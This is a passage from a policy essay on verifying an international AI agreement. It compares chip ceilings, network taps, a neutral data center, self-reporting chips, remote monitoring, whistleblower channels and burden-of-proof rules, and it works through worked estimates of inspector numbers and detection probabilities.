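Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more doubtful about copying the old systems, mainly because of dual use, pay and the speed of AI. They still want inspections, but to back up continuous monitoring. They also note that states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect. In an American-Chinese agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power, so the right to search a suspicious building could go unused for years.

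Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors cannot yet rule out deception by an AI company. This challenges optimism more directly, since the nuclear systems Baker admires were all built to cope with a host that might lie. Baker's later work with Kulp and others puts more weight on whistleblowers and on several overlapping methods, which suggests that he too would not rely on chips alone.

The comparison may be weakest on timing. The IAEA opened in 1957, missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, and did not get stronger rules until 1997. Baker recommends starting early with a limited system whose inspectors have the authority to expand it quickly when governments become alarmed. This is sensible, but nuclear inspectors had decades to learn from their failures, and plutonium, unlike AI, did not change during that time.

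## Rules and tools that would ask less of inspectors

Much of the work described so far comes from having to check that the assets are the project's best. Inspectors would have less to do if an agreement required them to check a simpler claim, or if they could rely more on equipment and the host's own records. Most of the proposals would help them check that assets are genuine or up to date, but few would help them find a cluster that the host has left out.

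### A ceiling instead of a ranking

A ceiling limits something inspectors can measure, such as the chips at a site or the operations in a training run, so nobody has to decide which of two models or clusters is better. The draft agreement on superintelligence mentioned at the start (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would use ceilings to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have.

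Suppose an agreement allows no more than 50,000 chips at any site, and one site has 650 racks with 72 chips each, the number in one of Nvidia's rack-sized machines. That makes 46,800 chips. At ten seconds a rack, one inspector can count the racks in under two hours. Replicas count toward the limit, as they do for missiles under New START, so nobody needs to show that the chips work.

The inspectors still have to look for racks in other rooms and check that no rack holds more than 72 chips. To break the limit by doubling the chips in some racks, the host would have to alter at least 45 of them. By the sampling formula, opening 41 racks at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack. This takes about 20 hours, assuming half an hour per rack.

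Now suppose the host says that the same site is its best cluster. Replicas matter again, so the inspectors test about 298 chips to rule out the possibility that 1% are fake, which takes about 150 hours, and then run a workload. Even if the site passes, the claim would be false if the host had a slightly larger cluster in another province.

| What inspectors must find out | "No more than 50,000 chips" | "This is your best cluster" |
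|---|---|---|
| Do the chips work? | No need, since replicas count as chips | Yes, by testing a sample |
| How good are they? | Only if the limit gives faster chips more weight | Yes, compared with every other cluster |
| What is at other sites? | Only whether any site exceeds 50,000 | Whether any cluster is better than this one |
| When does the finding lapse? | When a site grows past the limit | When any other cluster overtakes this one |

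If an agreement limits only the number of chips, a host can replace its chips with faster ones and stay within the limit. If the agreement gives faster chips more weight, the host has a reason to pass off new chips as old ones, the reverse of the usual decoy. Timing a workload would not expose this, since a host can make a fast chip run slowly. A specialist would have to open some servers and identify the chips.

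Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared sites. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 50,000 H100-equivalents draw about 42 megawatts, well below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch's analysts begin to miss sites. But governments can choose a higher ceiling. A ceiling of 200,000 would correspond to 170 megawatts, which is easier to find from above, but it would also permit much larger training runs. Governments can't choose the size when a host claims that a site is its best cluster, because inspectors must then look for undeclared sites larger than the one the host shows them.

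A host could also stay within the limit at each of three sites and train one model across all of them. To prevent that, an agreement would need a ceiling on the training run itself, which inspectors can't check by counting racks. Harack and colleagues distinguish blunt limits, such as rules on how owners may arrange their chips, from fine-grained controls on what the chips compute. Blunt limits reveal few secrets, but they hinder permitted work and can only make a large model slower and more expensive to train. One version allows fast connections only within a fixed set of chips. Harack and colleagues cite a rough estimate that such arrangements could make forbidden training about 100 times as expensive. Better methods of training over slow connections would reduce that added expense. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents,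 according to work that Ansari reviews.

A ceiling on chips is the most ready of these options. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras that show whether any leave, if the host lets them in. Most objections are to the limit itself. A project that expects to win a race has little reason to accept one, and Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than a given number of operations doesn't prove that it is safe.

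*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a weaker rule that might attract more support. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed size, but could make the run as large as they liked. This rule also avoids ranking, since inspectors only need to know whether an undeclared run crossed the threshold. Daley thinks the rule is most plausible while neither country can be sure that a lead would last. A country that expected a lead to be decisive would prefer to give no warning.

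### Devices that record what the chips compute

Even with a ceiling on training, inspectors still have to deal with logs that the host can forge. Several groups want to attach recording devices to the cables between chips so that inspectors don't have to trust the host's account of what it ran.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by one researcher, describes one such system, in which a simple device called a network tap copies the data passing between servers and calculates a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the data but changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors receive the fingerprints immediately, and the host keeps the data. Weeks later, the inspectors can pick some fingerprints at random and demand the matching data. The host can't substitute data from an innocent job,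 because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

The host will not want to hand over the data, which may include its best model. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data center, probably in a third country, that both sides would build, inspect and guard together. The host would send in the encrypted data, and the computers there would recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that these are the original data. They would then run the inspectors' tests, which can also stay secret, release only an agreed result, such as "within the limit", and delete the data. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the building without both sides' consent, and each side might reserve the right to wipe the machines if someone attacked the facility.

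If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at the data as a last resort. They might then have to live apart from most of society for a time to protect the host's secrets, which would make recruitment even harder.

Using taps and a neutral data center together, inspectors could determine whether a tested model is really the one the host trained (genuineness) and whether the host has since used its declared chips to train something better (currency). Both are hard to establish on a visit. The same tools would also help with completeness inside the declared halls, but they would record nothing at a cluster where nobody had installed a tap.

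Even inside the halls, Harack and colleagues say, their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because data can then enter and leave. AI agents now use such tools routinely, so much of a project's ordinary work might fall outside the scheme.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. A crash programme covering a few key data centers might take about a year, and a sturdier system covering more of them might take one to three years of intense effort. But Harack and colleagues also say that a highly secure data center raises security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they are not sure anyone can build the neutral data center. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round such devices until researchers have made substantial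 progress.

The existing prototypes are small. Amodo, the hardware company that publishes the newsletter, is building a pilot on a single rack of H200s, while the hypothetical hall has 3,125 racks. The startup Lucid Computing is testing devices on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices, and the failures are published too. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on what a first version should contain: declared workloads, devices that fit existing data centers, and a small checking cluster from which little information can leave.

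Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of what these devices would cost. The working draft sets a target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 30 halls with $3 billion of chips each, as in the earlier examples, 1% would be $900 million and 10% would be $9 billion. Even $900 million would pay for more than three years of the most expensive inspectorate in the comparison with the IAEA. The devices might therefore not save money, though they would save inspectors' time and spare the host some intrusion.

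They would also require guards, who would be much easier to hire than AI engineers. The draft assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, because nobody can yet rule out tampering by a capable state. If each of the 30 sites had one guard post, and each post took five people to staff around the clock, the scheme would need 150 guards.

### Chips that report on themselves

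Some proposals put the monitoring inside the chip. The most practical version reports where the chip is. A trusted server queries the chip, as in attestation, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Repeating this from several servers narrows down the chip's location.

Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is far cheaper than anything else in this comparison. The software is also one of the few tools that could help with completeness, because inspectors checking the chip balance could compare the list of chips sold with the list of chips that responded, and ask the owners about the rest.

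A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or too old to have the function, so at first many chips would fail to respond for innocent reasons. A response isn't conclusive either. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from one of today's chips and use it to give a false location. The chip could then work in a hidden cluster while another machine responded for it from the declared hall. Even a genuine response gives only a rough location, so inspectors couldn't tell whether the chip was in the declared hall or an undeclared one in the next town.

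Chips that count their own operations would be more useful for enforcing a ceiling on training. The extra circuits can be small. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its own software. As noted earlier, a secure built-in meter of this kind could take 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy.

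Governments might still refuse to believe a chip's report of its location. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so the Chinese government could not be sure what an American company had put inside. Governments would be more suspicious if the same circuits let someone abroad switch the chip off. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because it would give others political leverage over them, and notes that designs which divide control among several governments are still only concepts. A country could agree to location reporting and refuse remote control, but it would have to trust that its chips could not also be controlled remotely.

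### Continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring and send inspectors when the data looked wrong. Their proposed network would combine power grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies supply voluntarily. This would mostly help keep findings current, though the grid and export data could also help find undeclared sites.

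How much labour monitoring saves depends on how often it raises false alarms. The cheaper staffing plan from earlier, with one full visit and 12 small ones a year to each of 30 sites, needs about 47 inspectors. Suppose the agreement only limits training, so monitoring can replace all the small visits, but each alarm requires a three-day visit by three people. If the system raises a false alarm on 1% of days at each site, there will be about 110 a year, and 25 inspectors will be enough. At 5% of days, there will be nearly 550, and the scheme will need 64 inspectors, more than the 47 needed without monitoring. The two plans need the same number of inspectors when the false alarm rate is about 3.3%.

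These figures are illustrative, and there is little evidence on which rate to expect. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest a training run. The working draft on network taps warns that alarms will not deter anyone if a cheat can dismiss every one as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to tell malfunctions from violations. This kind of monitoring also couldn't replace the small visits if the claim concerned a project's best model, because power readings don't show how well a model scores on tests.

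Remote monitoring has long been used, but mostly in agreements with many members. The system for detecting nuclear tests, for example, has 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. A remote monitoring network between the United States and China would therefore be unusual.

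Two-party treaties also contain all ten clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with national technical means, such as a rival's satellites, and all seven that ban concealment. An AI agreement could easily include both rules. Putting a cluster underground or disguising its cooling equipment would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors who found such a site would not have to prove what the chips had been doing.

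They also want data on unusual computing activity to trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. That would remove a diplomatic obstacle, but a host would have good reason to argue for a very high threshold. An automatic trigger would also miss any cluster that produced no data.

### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a hidden site or model that no device would record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to set up, but nobody can predict how much doubt they would remove.

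A whistleblowing channel would need rules about what employees may report and to whom. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes that keep reports out of public view. For example, an engineer could tell the inspectors that an undeclared training run existed, but not how the model worked. This protects the company's secrets and gives the engineer a better defence if accused of stealing them.

Governments will raise the harder objections. Sharing state secrets without permission is often a crime, so both countries would probably have to change their laws to let citizens report a secret government project to foreigners. Security services would see this as encouraging espionage. They might accept having employees report to a joint office staffed by both countries, but an employee who feared his own government would have little reason to use it. A reporting channel costs little and needs no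 new technology, so it is probably worth having anyway, as long as inspectors don't treat a lack of reports as evidence of compliance.

### AI systems that read for inspectors

AI Frontiers suggests using AI systems to search a company's records. They could also look for cooling equipment in satellite images. MIRI suggests using them to classify workloads or run evaluations without leaking sensitive data, since a program can read a document and report only one agreed fact about it.

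Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. That was in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a host that disguises its jobs. Under the working draft, the software would screen millions of workloads a day. If it misclassified 5% of one million, it would make 50,000 mistakes a day, and inspectors could follow up very few. They would have to combine the software's results with other evidence or look only at large jobs.

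Daley raises the more basic objection that the same analysis that reveals a forbidden training run can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilize them. A host also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from the data it hands over today. If it provides less data as a result, the inspectors have more doubt and ask for more access. Better tools could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

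He suggests testing in advance how much each tool reveals, limiting how long inspectors keep the data, and letting the host check what they collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. These results are encouraging, but they are far from showing that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a rival state.

### Making the host account for every chip and job

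Most of these schemes require inspectors to find evidence of cheating. An agreement could instead require the host to show that it has complied. That is also hard, because the host would have to prove a negative, but Harack and colleagues think it helps somewhat that computing power is finite. The more of it a host accounts for, the less it can have used for anything forbidden.

In the earlier example of the hall's logs, the declared training run and the 19 unexplained days together came to about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just within the assumed limit. If the limit were 1.5 × 10²⁶, inspectors would ordinarily have to find out what happened in those 19 days. If the host bore the burden of proof, they would instead count the unexplained operations as training, and the host would be in breach unless it found better records.

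This rule could spare inspectors a great deal of investigation, and it gives the host a reason to keep good logs. A government could introduce it at once, because it requires a treaty clause but no new technology. Baker and colleagues mention a related rule from nuclear non-proliferation, under which inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach.

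Honest hosts would sometimes fail the test. If a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the figure given earlier for OpenAI, can't find records for 0.5% of them, 8,500 are unaccounted for. That may be due to poor bookkeeping, but it is more than the 6,800 that might suffice for a hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to either accuse a company that had only lost track of some chips or allow a margin of error that a cheat could use. The rule also depends on good records from manufacturers, because inspectors can only ask a company about chips that somebody knows it has.

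Secrecy is the greatest obstacle, because a host that accounts for every job has to reveal something about its military and intelligence work. Armed forces may not want a rival to know even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting such chips in sealed shipping containers, though they call the idea highly speculative. Both sides would inspect a container before the host moved it to a secret location, and devices inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it or run a forbidden job. One problem is that a rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and use the time at which the container's sensors reacted to locate it.

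States also have to agree to be judged this way. A government that could be found in breach because of missing paperwork will ask for a higher limit, a larger margin of error or a list of exempt sites. Each concession makes the agreement easier to sign but also means that inspections reveal less.

### Choosing how much doubt to accept

Even together, these measures would leave some chance that a host had an undeclared cluster. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

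Each government chose its number through a political judgment about how much doubt it could live with, not a calculation by seismologists. More visits would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. Besides the gap between three and seven visits, the governments disagreed about procedures and wording. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the hardest kind to verify.

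Some of the doubt was technical, because a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with critics citing every imaginable way to cheat as proof that an agreement is worthless.

For AI, the equivalent choice would be how large an undeclared training run the system must be able to detect, with what probability, and how soon. For example, governments might demand a 90% chance of finding a run on 50,000 chips within a month, and accept that they would probably miss one on 5,000. The deadline matters more than it did for nuclear tests because, as Daley points out, a system that finds a run only after the host has trained and copied the model has given no warning.

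Allowing more challenge inspections would also help, but how much depends on the quality of the leads. Suppose a country has one hidden cluster in one of 40 suspicious buildings, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 7.5% chance of finding it, and seven have a 17.5% chance. If satellites and informants narrow the list to ten buildings, seven visits have a 70% chance and three have a 30% chance, which is still higher than the chance from seven visits with the longer list.

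Whether 30% is enough depends on what the host stands to gain or lose. The working draft on network taps borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If the host would lose twice what it hoped to gain, inspectors need a detection probability above 50%, so they would have to visit seven of the ten buildings rather than three. If it would lose four times what it hoped to gain, three visits would be enough. No instrument can measure these losses and gains, and a government that believed a lead in AI would be decisive might take the risk at almost any probability of detection.

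Joint experiments could narrow the technical part of the dispute. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods for monitoring nuclear tests, and these later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley recommends a much faster version for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies from both countries repeatedly test what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Because a new best model appears every nine weeks or so, negotiators would have to choose their first numbers before most results were in, and expect to change them.
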